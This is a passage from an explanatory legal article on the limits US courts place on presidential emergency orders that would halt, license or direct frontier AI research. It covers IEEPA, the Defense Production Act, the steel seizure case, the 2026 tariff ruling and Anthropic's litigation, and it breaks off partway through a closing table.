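# Judicial limits on emergency executive orders aimed at AI developers

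## Orders that would halt, license or direct AI research, and the questions a court asks

An executive order is a written instruction from the president of the United States to federal agencies. An emergency order is a presidential order, or an agency order made at the president's direction, that claims urgent powers and takes effect without new legislation. In recent years lawyers and officials have discussed using emergency orders on frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of the day. A developer can challenge an order in federal court, and a judge who finds that the president lacked the power to issue it can suspend it or strike it down.

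Congress has not passed a statute specifically for halting, licensing or directing AI research. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether the government could license the making and release of frontier models under existing law, and their short answer was "no". Most of the survey covers partial substitutes, some of which they expected to face serious legal challenges. A president who thought the danger could not wait for Congress would have to rely on those substitutes.

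### Three kinds of order

A halt order might forbid any company, for 90 days, to start or continue a training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a stated size. Its purpose is delay, so a company that wins its case after the 90 days have passed gains very little.

A licensing order lets work continue with permission. A developer might need a permit from the Commerce Department before training or releasing a large model. The order's effect then depends largely on what standard the permit office applies, how long it may take to decide, and whether an applicant can appeal a refusal.

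A direction order requires a company to do something, such as give government testers access to an unreleased model or assign staff to specified safety work. Compliance can be hard to undo, because officials who have examined a model cannot unlearn what they saw.

Such orders are plausible. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to report on their training and safety tests. In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on defense supplies. LawAI judged that he probably meant the part of the Act that compels companies to act. The kinds of order can also overlap. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department's export-control letter of June 12, 2026 restricted access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic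 had to take two models offline for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had taken a softer approach and ordered a voluntary framework for pre-release access, which is described in Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result voluntary in name only.

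The argument for such powers is mostly about time. Ball and Frazier (2026) point out in *Kicking the Tires* that developers learn what a model can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against its misuse. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos model. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. The Center for American Progress' *The White House*, written during the Biden administration, urged officials to prepare an emergency plan before any crisis, with criteria for triggering it. Its scenarios ranged from trading algorithms that all sell the same asset at once to AI help with biological warfare.

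But speed is just as useful to a president who wants to punish one company or favour its rival, and an official who need not hear the company's side may get the facts wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took both worries seriously in June 2026, when he called for mandatory outside testing of models, including for automated research that could accelerate other risks, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Rozenshtein reports that he also wanted the government to have the power to block models that testing showed to be unacceptably risky, along with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

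### What declaring an emergency adds

An executive order binds federal agencies because the president runs them, but it binds a private company only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president power over that company. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, similarly said that President Trump's order against state AI laws gave the Justice Department and other agencies no new legal powers.

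Declaring a national emergency does not change this. Congress has written emergency powers into many separate statutes, each with its own wording and limits, and a declaration activates only those statutes. In the early 1970s, a U.S. Senate committee found that four proclaimed emergencies were still in effect, the oldest from March 1933, and that together they gave force to 470 provisions of federal law.

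Congress answered with the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (50 U.S.C. §§ 1601–1651), which ended the powers that rested on the old emergencies and set a procedure for new ones. The president must publish the declaration in the Federal Register, name the statutes he intends to use, and keep records of the rules that agencies issue under them. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. The Act does not define "national emergency", as Bullock and colleagues note, so the procedure does little to stop a president from declaring one over AI.

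It is therefore useful to check which statute an emergency order cites. Usually that has been the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president control transactions involving foreign interests during a declared emergency. It was the sole or main statute in 65 of the 71 emergencies that presidents had declared under the 1976 Act by 2021. An order that declared an AI emergency and cited IEEPA would give the president IEEPA's powers, subject to all of its limits.

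### The powers a president might claim

Six sources of power come up most often in proposals for AI. One is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which the Commerce Department licenses exports of sensitive goods, software and technology.

| Power | What the government could do | To whom | Emergency declaration needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent constitutional power | Act against an immediate threat without a statute; the extent is in dispute | Potentially anyone | No |
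| IEEPA | Investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions with a foreign element | People and companies under US jurisdiction, where the threat comes wholly or largely from abroad | Yes |
| DPA | Put defense orders first, allocate materials and services, demand information | US companies | No |
| ECRA | Require a licence for exports, including some releases of technology to foreigners inside the country | Exporters, and US persons who support certain foreign uses | No |
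| Procurement law | Attach conditions to federal contracts | Contractors | No |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Close or take over radio stations and some devices; in war or under threat of war, wire facilities too | Their owners | Yes |

If an American company trains a model in the United States, on its own computers and for American customers, a president who wants to stop the training run has few powers to rely on. IEEPA requires a foreign element, ECRA requires an export, and procurement law requires a federal contract. That leaves the DPA, which has mainly been used to get things made, and whatever power the Constitution itself provides. Ball and Frazier consider the DPA an unlikely basis even for compulsory testing. The DPA is also temporary. The extension in force in early 2026 ran through September of that year, so any later use of the Act depends on whether Congress has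 renewed it.

Procurement law is a milder tool and probably more likely to survive in court. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act lets the president set policies for government purchasing, and courts have generally required only a "reasonably close nexus" between a contract condition and the statute's aim of economical and efficient buying. A federal district court applied that test when it upheld an order requiring contractors to check the immigration status of new hires. Bullock and colleagues think a court would probably also uphold safety conditions in federal AI contracts. But as the Center for American Progress acknowledges, three federal courts of appeals blocked President Biden's order requiring COVID-19 vaccination of contractors' staff, and one of them held that the statute did not clearly authorize it. A developer can also avoid the conditions by giving up its federal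 business, so procurement law is a poor way to halt AI research.

### Why section 706 is a weak basis

Some writers find Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, headed "War powers of President", alarming. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) presents it as an unchecked power to take over or close communications facilities, with "war" and "national emergency" left undefined. The Center for American Progress calls the bounds of Section 706(c) "quite broad" because so many everyday devices, such as smartphones, emit electromagnetic radiation.

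The wording, in section 606 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, is narrower. Subsection (c) applies in any proclaimed national emergency, but for radiation-emitting devices in general it only lets the president suspend or amend the rules of the Federal Communications Commission, and suspending a radio rule does not stop anyone from training a model. The power to close or seize equipment covers radio stations, and devices that emit within a certain range of frequencies and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress clarified this passage in 1951 with enemy navigation in mind. Bullock and colleagues accept that many modern computers technically fit the description, though servers that communicate through optical fibre may not. They are unsure that any court would apply the section to AI systems.

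Cables fall under subsection (d), which requires the president to proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. An AI emergency would not be enough. A Justice Department opinion from the Second World War era found no specific emergency power over cables in the Act, although its author thought the president might act as commander in chief. Congress added subsection (d) in January 1942.

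The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania fears that a president could instead use subsection (a) to slow down data centres. That subsection lets the president tell carriers, such as telephone companies, which communications to put first. This power also depends on a war, although the center is right that it can be hard to determine when a war has ended.

The penalties would do little to deter a large company. A firm that willfully defied a valid order could be fined at most $5,000, unless it meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, though its managers could go to prison for up to a year. Precedent gives little guidance. Bullock and colleagues write that no president has used subsection (c). That is doubtful for radio, because the notes in the U.S. Code list an order of December 10, 1941 on the use and control of radio stations. Using subsection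 (c) against AI would still be new, and Ball and Frazier dismiss the idea in one sentence as a stretched reading that courts would probably reject.

### Five questions for a court

A lawyer with an emergency order on the desk can work through it in this order:

1. Is there a power? The order must rest on a clause of the Constitution or on a statute.
2. Does the text of that power reach this order? A statute about exports may not cover research that never leaves the building.
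3. Does the order violate the developer's rights? A president with a valid power still may not use it to punish speech or to deny a company fair procedure, which is what much of Anthropic's 2026 litigation over its "supply chain risk" label is about.
4. Can this plaintiff sue? It must show that the order injures it, and it must choose the right court. A developer named in the order has an easy time of this. A customer or a university researcher may not.
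5. Will a court act in time?

A developer can win on any one of three grounds: the president had no power to issue the order, the statute invoked is too narrow to cover it, or the order violates the developer's rights. The developer must also have standing to sue. Judges often decide standing first because a court without jurisdiction cannot rule on the merits. Timing matters most for a halt order, which may expire before a court decides whether it was lawful.

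How long a case takes depends partly on how far it is appealed. Most federal cases begin in a district court, where one judge hears the evidence. Some begin in a specialized court instead, such as tariff cases, which go to the Court of International Trade. The losing side can appeal to a court of appeals, where normally three judges review the decision for errors. The Supreme Court is above the courts of appeals and chooses most of the cases it hears.

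Courts at every level can issue final rulings, which settle whether the order is lawful, or interim rulings, which settle what happens in the meantime and rest on a prediction of who will win. A district judge may grant a preliminary injunction, which suspends the government's action while the lawsuit continues. A higher court may then grant a stay, which suspends the judge's ruling and puts the order back into force. The Supreme Court handles interim and final matters separately. The law professor Steve Vladeck distinguishes emergency applications, which ask for interim relief, from "plenary" review, in which the Court takes up the whole case.

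The Court of International Trade ruled against President Trump's IEEPA tariffs in 2025. A court of appeals stayed that ruling on June 10, and on September 9 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on an expedited schedule, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site. The Court struck the tariffs down on February 20, 2026, more than eight months after the stay. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) examines that decision. A 90-day halt order that took effect on the day of the stay would have expired on September 8, the day before the Supreme Court took the case.

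## When the president cites no statute: the steel seizure case

An emergency order that cites no statute can rest only on the powers the Constitution gives the president. In the leading case on such orders, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A developer ordered to stop a training run would almost certainly cite the case.

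### The strike and the seizure

In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on a new contract. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could only recommend terms. The union put off its strike while the Board worked. In March 1952 the union accepted the Board's proposals, but the companies rejected them. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

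A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, saying that Congress could reject the seizure. Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

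Two statutes, one of them the DPA, did allow the government to take property under certain conditions. The government's lawyers admitted that it had not met those conditions and called the DPA procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. They relied instead on an "inherent" power, which they drew from the president's combined duties as chief executive and commander in chief.

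Congress had already considered giving presidents this kind of power in 1947, when it debated the Taft-Hartley Act, a law on labour disputes. The House rejected, by more than three to one, an amendment that would have let the president seize struck industries to protect public health and security. The Act instead let the president appoint a board of inquiry and ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days. If that failed, he had to report to Congress, which could pass a law for that dispute. Truman did not use this procedure in the steel dispute, though the Wage Stabilization Board's work had already delayed the strike by 99 days.

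On June 2, 1952, the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three (Annenberg Classroom). Each of the six justices in the majority wrote his own opinion, and their reasons differ in ways that matter for AI.

### Black's rule and Jackson's categories

Justice Black, writing for the Court, held that the president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act authorized the seizure. The Constitution lets the president recommend and veto laws, but it leaves lawmaking to Congress. Black observed that Truman's order had the form of a statute, because it gave reasons for a policy, set rules of conduct and authorized an official to write more rules. Even if earlier presidents had also seized businesses, Black reasoned, Congress had not lost its lawmaking power as a result. A judge who follows Black has little reason to ask how serious the emergency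 is.

Justice Jackson joined Black's opinion but added a concurrence, and later courts have made heavy use of it. He argued that the president's power rises and falls with what Congress has done, and he sorted cases into three groups:

- Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president then has his own powers plus everything that Congress can delegate, and a challenger will find it hard to win.
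- Congress is silent. The president has only his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may both have authority. Jackson thought that the outcome here would probably depend on events more than on legal theory.
- Congress has refused, expressly or by implication. The president has his own powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject. He can win only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

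Jackson put the steel seizure among the cases in which Congress had denied the president the power he claimed. Congress had passed three sets of rules on when the government could take over plants or intervene in strikes, and Truman had followed none of them.

Three other justices relied on what Congress had done. Justice Frankfurter treated Congress's rejection of seizure in 1947 as equivalent to a written prohibition. Justice Burton considered it controlling that Congress had prescribed procedures for this type of emergency and left seizure out of them. Justice Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme*, an early case showing that a limited grant of power can amount to a refusal of anything wider. Congress had authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports, and the Court held that the president could not extend this to a ship coming from one.

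Justice Douglas argued that only Congress could authorize the seizure, because the government must compensate the owner of a plant it seizes and only Congress can raise the funds. His argument would apply readily to an order that took over a developer's computers, but less well to a halt order, since the government would not be using the developer's property.

### The dissenters' case for emergency power

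Chief Justice Vinson dissented, joined by Justices Reed and Minton. He began with uncontested facts. American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea, and the secretary of defense had sworn that a stoppage would soon cut the production of weapons and munitions of all kinds. Military goods used 84% of the national output of certain alloy steels.

Vinson argued that Truman was carrying out the law. Congress had ordered both a military build-up and a programme to control prices. A strike would have wrecked the build-up, and a price rise large enough to satisfy the companies would have wrecked the controls. Truman had preserved both programmes until Congress could act, much as a court uses a stay to preserve a case. Vinson wrote that a president who could only send Congress a message and wait would be a "messenger-boy". He also cited earlier seizures. Lincoln seized the rail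 and telegraph lines into Washington without a statute, and Franklin Roosevelt seized a California aircraft plant in June 1941, before the United States was at war.

The 1941 seizure was awkward for Jackson, who had defended it as Roosevelt's attorney general. Vinson quoted him at length. Jackson replied that a judge cannot treat an advocate's statements as legal authority, even his own, and that the two seizures differed decisively.

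Jackson also answered more broadly that the framers knew about emergencies but expressly provided only one emergency power, which was to suspend habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention). He pointed to Germany between the wars, where the president could suspend individual rights in a crisis and governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years. He thought Congress could grant emergency powers quickly enough. In 1939 the attorney general had listed 99 statutes that already granted them.

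The case does not, however, rule out all emergency power without a statute. Clark believed that the Constitution gives the president "extensive authority in times of grave and imperative national emergency", provided Congress has not laid down a procedure of its own. The three dissenters also accepted some such power, making four justices out of nine. Burton said that the Court was not dealing with an imminent invasion or a threatened attack. Frankfurter left open what a president could do if there were no legislation on the subject, or if a seizure were short and ended automatically unless Congress approved it. The encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* counts only Black and Douglas as insisting on specific constitutional or statutory authority. A government lawyer defending an AI order would draw on these passages.

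### How the categories worked in later cases

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the settlement that freed the American hostages in Iran. Under it, the president cancelled court orders that tied up Iranian assets for the benefit of American creditors, and he suspended the creditors' claims so that an international tribunal could hear them. The US Supreme Court upheld both steps. It found that Congress had specifically authorized the president to cancel the court orders. No statute specifically authorized him to suspend the claims, so the Court relied on the character of related statutes, including IEEPA, and on a long history in which Congress had let presidents settle claims against foreign governments. In a passage that Open Casebook reprints, the Court called Jackson's three categories useful but said that cases fall along a spectrum between them.

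A president defending an AI order would be unlikely to be able to rely on past practice in the same way. Frankfurter had already written in *Youngstown* that a practice counts only if it is systematic and unbroken, and Congress has long known about it without objecting. His example was a 1915 case about public land, which presidents had temporarily withdrawn from sale 252 times over 80 years. He found only three earlier factory seizures comparable to Truman's, all between June and December 1941, and thought them far too few. Presidents have no comparable record of ordering private researchers to stop work. The successful precedents also concerned foreign claims and the government's own land, where a president has a larger role than in a private laboratory.

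*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) is an unusual case in which a president defied a statute and won. Congress had said that Americans born in Jerusalem could have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth in their passports, and the State Department refused to do it. Because the president was acting against the stated will of Congress, the US Supreme Court held that he could win only if his power over the issue was both "exclusive" and "conclusive", and found that his power met both conditions. According to Lawfare's *Summary of the Court's Opinion This Morning in Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the majority reasoned that the president alone can recognize a foreign state and that Congress cannot make him contradict that recognition in an official statement.

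The Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) suggested that this reasoning could help the executive in later disputes over foreign affairs. It would help very little with domestic research. Black said it was "beyond question" that Congress could adopt policies like those in Truman's order, which dealt with private property and industrial relations. To give the president the same victory, a court would have to find that Congress has no power over domestic AI research, which is hard to imagine. A president might well have sole charge of negotiating a joint training pause with another country, but he would still need some legal basis for imposing it on an American company.

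### Where AI orders fall

The table shows where each of the three kinds of AI order would probably fall if a president issued it citing only the Constitution.

| Order | What Congress has done | Closest point in the steel case |
|---|---|---|
| Halt: no training runs above a stated size for 90 days | Mostly silent | Frankfurter's open question about short, temporary action |
| Licensing: no training or release without a permit | Silent about domestic work, though it has set up licensing for exports | Black's objection that the order had the form of a statute |
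| Direction: give testers access to a model, or do assigned work | Closest to refusal, because the DPA sets terms for compelling companies | The government's decision to bypass the DPA |

The direction order is the weakest of these. Congress has specified when and how the government may compel companies to serve national defense, and a president who ignored those terms because they were slow would be repeating Truman's mistake. A permit system for domestic training conflicts with less legislation, but it would need standards, deadlines and an office to write more rules, so a judge who followed Black would easily recognize it as lawmaking. The ship case also suggests an argument that Congress, by requiring licences for exports, chose not to require them for domestic training. That argument is not strong, since Congress may never have thought about AI training when it wrote the export law.

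A president would normally cite a statute. If the statute covers the order, Congress has authorized it, which resolves most of this problem. Otherwise, the order depends on the president's own powers, and the limits Congress wrote into the statute may count against him.

#### Do failed and pending bills show refusal?

Developers may argue that Congress refused the power by considering AI licensing bills without passing them, but the steel case supports this argument less than it seems to. In 1947 Congress debated seizure thoroughly, voted it down, and then enacted a law with a different procedure for the same emergency. Burton expressly distinguished this from an emergency in which Congress "takes no action and outlines no governmental policy". A bill still waiting for a vote is much closer to such inaction, and a court would probably treat it as silence.

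Even a failed bill can be ambiguous evidence of what Congress wanted. Vinson recalled that in 1941 a senator proposed giving the president power to seize plants where a stoppage would hold up the defense effort. Congress did not approve the proposal that session, but some opponents had argued that it was unnecessary because the president already had the power. An AI bill might fail for the same reason, or because members wanted a stronger one, or because the session ran out.

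The answer would change if Congress passed a general AI law after rejecting an amendment that would have let the president halt training, much as it rejected seizure power in 1947. Until then, a developer has a better argument that congressional silence gives the president no power than that Congress has denied him the power. Black's opinion directly supports the argument from silence. Jackson's supports it less reliably, because he thought congressional inaction might sometimes invite a president to act.

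#### Does a threat to national survival change the result?

Truman lost even though no justice in the majority disputed that a steel strike would be dangerous. Proof of a serious emergency is therefore not enough where Congress has prescribed another way to deal with it. The seriousness of the emergency may matter a great deal where Congress is silent, because Clark wrote that the president's power in such cases depends on how grave the situation is.

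This makes a short halt order the best candidate for a claim of inherent power. The president could set a fixed end date, send the order to Congress the same day and ask for a vote. Truman's order had no end date and was to run until Sawyer judged that the government no longer needed the mills. A president who kept renewing a 90-day halt would lose much of this advantage.

The president would also need evidence. Vinson himself quoted an 1872 decision in which the Court said the government must show an emergency to justify taking property. In the steel case the danger was easy to demonstrate, because everyone knew what the mills produced and when the strike would begin. The danger from a training run may be a forecast about a model that does not exist yet. Test results from a nearly finished model would be more persuasive, especially if they showed a risk of harm within days. If the harm is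 months away, a judge will ask why Congress cannot act first. Frankfurter made a similar point about strikes, which usually give Congress enough warning to start work on a law.

Even if a halt were well drafted and supported by strong evidence, a court would have to decide a question that the steel case left open. The halt's chances of being upheld are uncertain, though clearly better than those of Truman's seizure.

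The president's role as commander in chief adds less support for such an order. The government relied on that role in 1952, citing cases that gave military commanders broad powers in a theatre of war. Black answered that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was a job for the nation's lawmakers, "not for its military authorities". Jackson would have given the president wide latitude to use force against the outside world, but none to use it at home because of a lawful economic dispute. He wrote that the title did not make the president commander in chief of the country's "industries and its inhabitants". Civilian researchers training a model in an American data centre are doing lawful domestic work, even if the army wants or fears the model. The president's claim would be stronger if a hostile state had taken control of a model and was using it to attack the power grid. That is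 close to the threatened attack on which Burton reserved judgment, and an order to disconnect the model would be far easier to defend than a general ban on research.

### Judge Lin's ruling on the president's directive to agencies

In 2026 a court applied *Youngstown* in a lawsuit brought by an AI company, Anthropic. On February 27 President Trump announced on social media that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though some agencies, including the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. Several agencies cut off access to Claude the same day. Anthropic sued the agencies, arguing, among other things, that the directive was ultra vires, meaning wholly outside the president's legal powers.

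Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that claim on August 27 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Law & Crime's *Judge finds 'empty invocation of national security' was no 'blank check'* (2026) reported that this was one of the few points the government won. Lin accepted the rule from the steel case that a court can stop agencies from carrying out a president's order if neither Congress nor the Constitution gives the president the power to issue it. She objected to how Anthropic had argued the point.

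Anthropic had argued that the president had neither statutory nor constitutional authority for the directive, mentioning four procurement statutes as examples and Congress's control over spending. Lin noted that Anthropic was not suing for a violation of any particular procurement statute. She cited *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that claiming the president exceeded his statutory authority is not, by itself, a constitutional claim. That left the argument that he had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin found that a few passing references were not enough to show he had clearly done so.

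Her reasoning takes up one paragraph, and she did not hold that a president may always order agencies to drop a supplier. The directive failed on other grounds anyway, because Lin found that it punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied the company due process. (In a separate case, a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on September 25, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.)

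The steel companies did not face the *Dalton* problem, because the government admitted that no statute supported the seizure. A president who cites a statute, even a doubtful one, can argue that the dispute is only about what the statute means. In its pleadings, a developer should therefore challenge the statutory basis separately and explain in detail why the Constitution does not authorize the order either.

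### Buying from a laboratory and commanding one

Lin's ruling on this claim would give the government little help in defending an order to halt research. The government has to decide which software its agencies use, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. Procurement statutes and the First Amendment limit that choice, but a president who tells agencies what to buy is at least instructing people who work for him, which the staff of a private laboratory do not.

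A little over an hour after the president's announcement, Defense Secretary Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This went beyond the government's own purchases and tried to control what private companies did with each other. The Justice Department conceded in March that the ban had "no legal effect", Law & Crime reported, and Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. The statute he relied on let him exclude a supplier from certain sensitive military systems, but not order every defense contractor to stop working with that supplier.

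Losing federal customers can seriously damage a company, and Anthropic had evidence that the combined measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. But the president's directive to agencies did not forbid Anthropic to train models or to sell them outside the federal government. A halt order would forbid training, even by a developer that had never sold anything to the government.

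## What the economic emergency statute allows after the tariff ruling

A president who wanted to stop a developer with no government contracts would probably turn first to IEEPA, which lets him prohibit transactions with a foreign element. The Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not let him impose tariffs. That ruling gives AI developers less protection than it might seem to, because a halt order would use powers the statute names.

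### From the declaration to the order

The text of the statute, which appears in the U.S. Code as *International Emergency Economic Powers*, takes a president through four steps:

1. He identifies an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Its source must lie "in whole or substantial part outside the United States".
2. He declares a national emergency over that threat. He may use the powers only against that threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration.
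3. He chooses an action. He may investigate a transaction, or block it while an investigation is pending. He may regulate it, direct and compel it, nullify or void it, and prevent or prohibit it. He may do so through instructions, licences or other means.
4. He applies the action to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The person or property must also be under US jurisdiction.

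The verbs in the third step cover every kind of AI order. A president could prohibit a training run, require a licence for it, or direct and compel a company to hand something over. The power to block during an investigation would especially suit a short halt, because the president could use it before reaching any conclusion about the danger. The fourth step is the difficult one for a purely domestic training run.

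The president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", report to it immediately on what he has done and why, and update it every six months, but he does not need its agreement. He can also require anyone to report under oath on transactions the statute covers and to produce the records. This power would apply to a developer's contracts with foreign customers, but probably not to the safety tests of a model with no foreign connection.

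A developer would take a serious risk by ignoring the order while it sued. The civil penalty can reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the maximum for a $500 million computing contract would be $1 billion. A person who willfully violates an order can go to prison for up to 20 years. Suppliers would also have little reason to refuse to comply, because the statute shields good-faith compliance from liability, so a cloud company could cut off a developer without fearing a suit for breach of contract.

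IEEPA does not let the president take ownership of an American company's models. He can confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreign persons, organizations or countries that took part.

### How far courts review the declaration

The government argued in the tariff case that no court can review a declaration of emergency, and the Supreme Court decided the case without settling that question. In a part of his opinion that two other justices joined, Chief Justice Roberts observed that Congress would need a veto-proof majority to end an emergency against the president's wishes. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, and the oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

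Lower courts have treated an emergency declaration separately from the actions the government takes under it. In 2020 two district judges heard challenges to restrictions on the video app TikTok, and in both cases the government argued that only Congress could oversee IEEPA emergencies. Judge Wendy Beetlestone rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Marland v. Trump* (2020). She followed a 1982 appeals decision in accepting that declaring or continuing an emergency may be a political question, but concluded that a court can still decide whether the resulting action stays within the powers Congress gave. Judge Carl Nichols reached a similar result in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), where TikTok had not challenged the declaration itself.

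A developer is therefore unlikely to win by arguing that AI is no emergency. It has a somewhat better argument if the threat comes from inside the country, because the statute's powers can be used only against a threat with a foreign source. In the tariff case, Roberts paraphrased this condition as a threat "originating primarily" abroad, which is stricter than the statute's wording, but the outcome did not depend on that paraphrase. Judges may still hesitate to second-guess the president's account of where a threat comes from. If he relied on classified information, the government may show it to the judge but not to the developer.

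The threat a president names also limits what the order can do. A president could plausibly say that foreign spies want to steal a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone with the right computers can use to run it. That threat has a foreign source and would support security rules or a ban on foreign access. It is a weaker reason to stop all training, though the government could reply that a model cannot be stolen if it is never trained. The danger that an American laboratory will lose control of its own model has a domestic source, even if the harm would spread worldwide.

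An order that relies on an old emergency can also be challenged as unrelated to that emergency. The TikTok restrictions relied on a 2019 declaration about foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology. The plaintiffs before Beetlestone argued that banning TikTok did not respond to that emergency, but she did not need to decide the point. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, finds the same declaration a poor basis for restricting foreigners' access to American AI, because the government designed it for imports. A president can easily avoid this dispute by declaring a new emergency.

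### The tariff case

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and over trade deficits, and imposed tariffs to deal with each. The drug tariffs were 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and, at first, 10% on most Chinese goods. The trade-deficit tariffs were at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Small businesses and 12 states sued.

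The government conceded that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so it had to show that IEEPA grants that power. It relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that these words do not authorize tariffs.

Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that the power to regulate something does not ordinarily include the power to tax it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of securities, but the government agreed that the agency cannot tax the trades. The government could not point to any statute in which "regulate" included taxation. IEEPA also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

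Roberts then looked at the verbs around "regulate". Each describes a way to sanction foreign actors or to control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and none involves raising revenue. No president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in almost half a century. Roberts and two others in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, the rule that the executive needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political significance. The other three justices in the majority found the ordinary reading of the statute sufficient.

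Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026), he argued that tariffs fit the dictionary definition of "regulate" because they control imports by rule, and that since the founding Americans have understood Congress's own power to "regulate" foreign commerce to include tariffs. He also relied on two decisions from just before Congress passed IEEPA in 1977. In 1975 an appeals court upheld some of President Nixon's tariffs under the same words in an earlier statute, and in 1976 the Supreme Court allowed a president to charge licence fees under a statute that let him "adjust" imports. Kavanaugh thought Congress would therefore have expected IEEPA to permit tariffs too.

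Roberts replied that a single, limited ruling by a specialized appeals court had not settled what the words meant. He also rejected the argument that a president who may ban imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. He wrote that tariffs differ "in kind, not degree" from IEEPA's other powers.

### What the ruling means for halts, licences and fees

The exchange between Roberts and the dissenters over import bans is the most useful one for a government lawyer defending an AI order. The dissenters started from the president's power to prohibit imports, which Roberts did not dispute. He cited past uses of IEEPA as examples of what the statute's verbs allow, including a 2001 ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and a 1995 ban on dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Justice Gorsuch, who voted against the tariffs, remarked that the statute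 permits "greater restrictions" than tariffs because the president can nullify, prevent and void imports.

A developer could not defeat a halt order simply by citing the tariff ruling, because the order would rely on the power to prohibit and would raise no money. The majority also declined to say how far the power to "regulate … importation" extends, so the government could still cite that power to defend lesser restrictions.

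The developer could make better use of Roberts's remark that IEEPA's verbs concern foreign actors and Americans "engaged in foreign commerce". A company that trains a model in the United States for American customers is neither. Justice Jackson's separate opinion supports the same argument. The Congressional Research Service reports that she concluded from the committee reports behind IEEPA that Congress meant to delegate power over "foreign property transactions". However, Roberts's remark was not essential to the result, and Jackson wrote only for herself.

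IEEPA lists licences among the means the president may use, so he could more safely require a permit for a foreign transaction than charge for one. Roberts refused to extend the 1976 decision on licence fees to IEEPA because the statute in that case had broader wording and referred to duties. If the Commerce Department charged developers a large fee for each permit, or a levy on each unit of computing power, the charge would face much the same objection as the tariffs. The Court did not say whether an agency could charge a small fee to cover its paperwork.

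Gorsuch discussed an 1857 case that shows another risk with high fees. An Alabama town with the power to license liquor sellers had set the price of a licence at $1,000. The court held that this amounted to a ban, which the town's charter did not authorize. IEEPA does authorize bans, so a president who wanted to restrict foreign dealings in AI would have a stronger legal position if he prohibited them and granted free exceptions than if he charged prohibitively high fees.

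### Does an American laboratory have enough foreign connections?

Most large AI companies have some foreign investors, customers, staff or equipment. The president can regulate something through each of these connections, but rarely the training run itself.

| Foreign connection | What an IEEPA order could plausibly reach | Why training might continue |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Sales and cloud services to people abroad | The developer can train for American customers |
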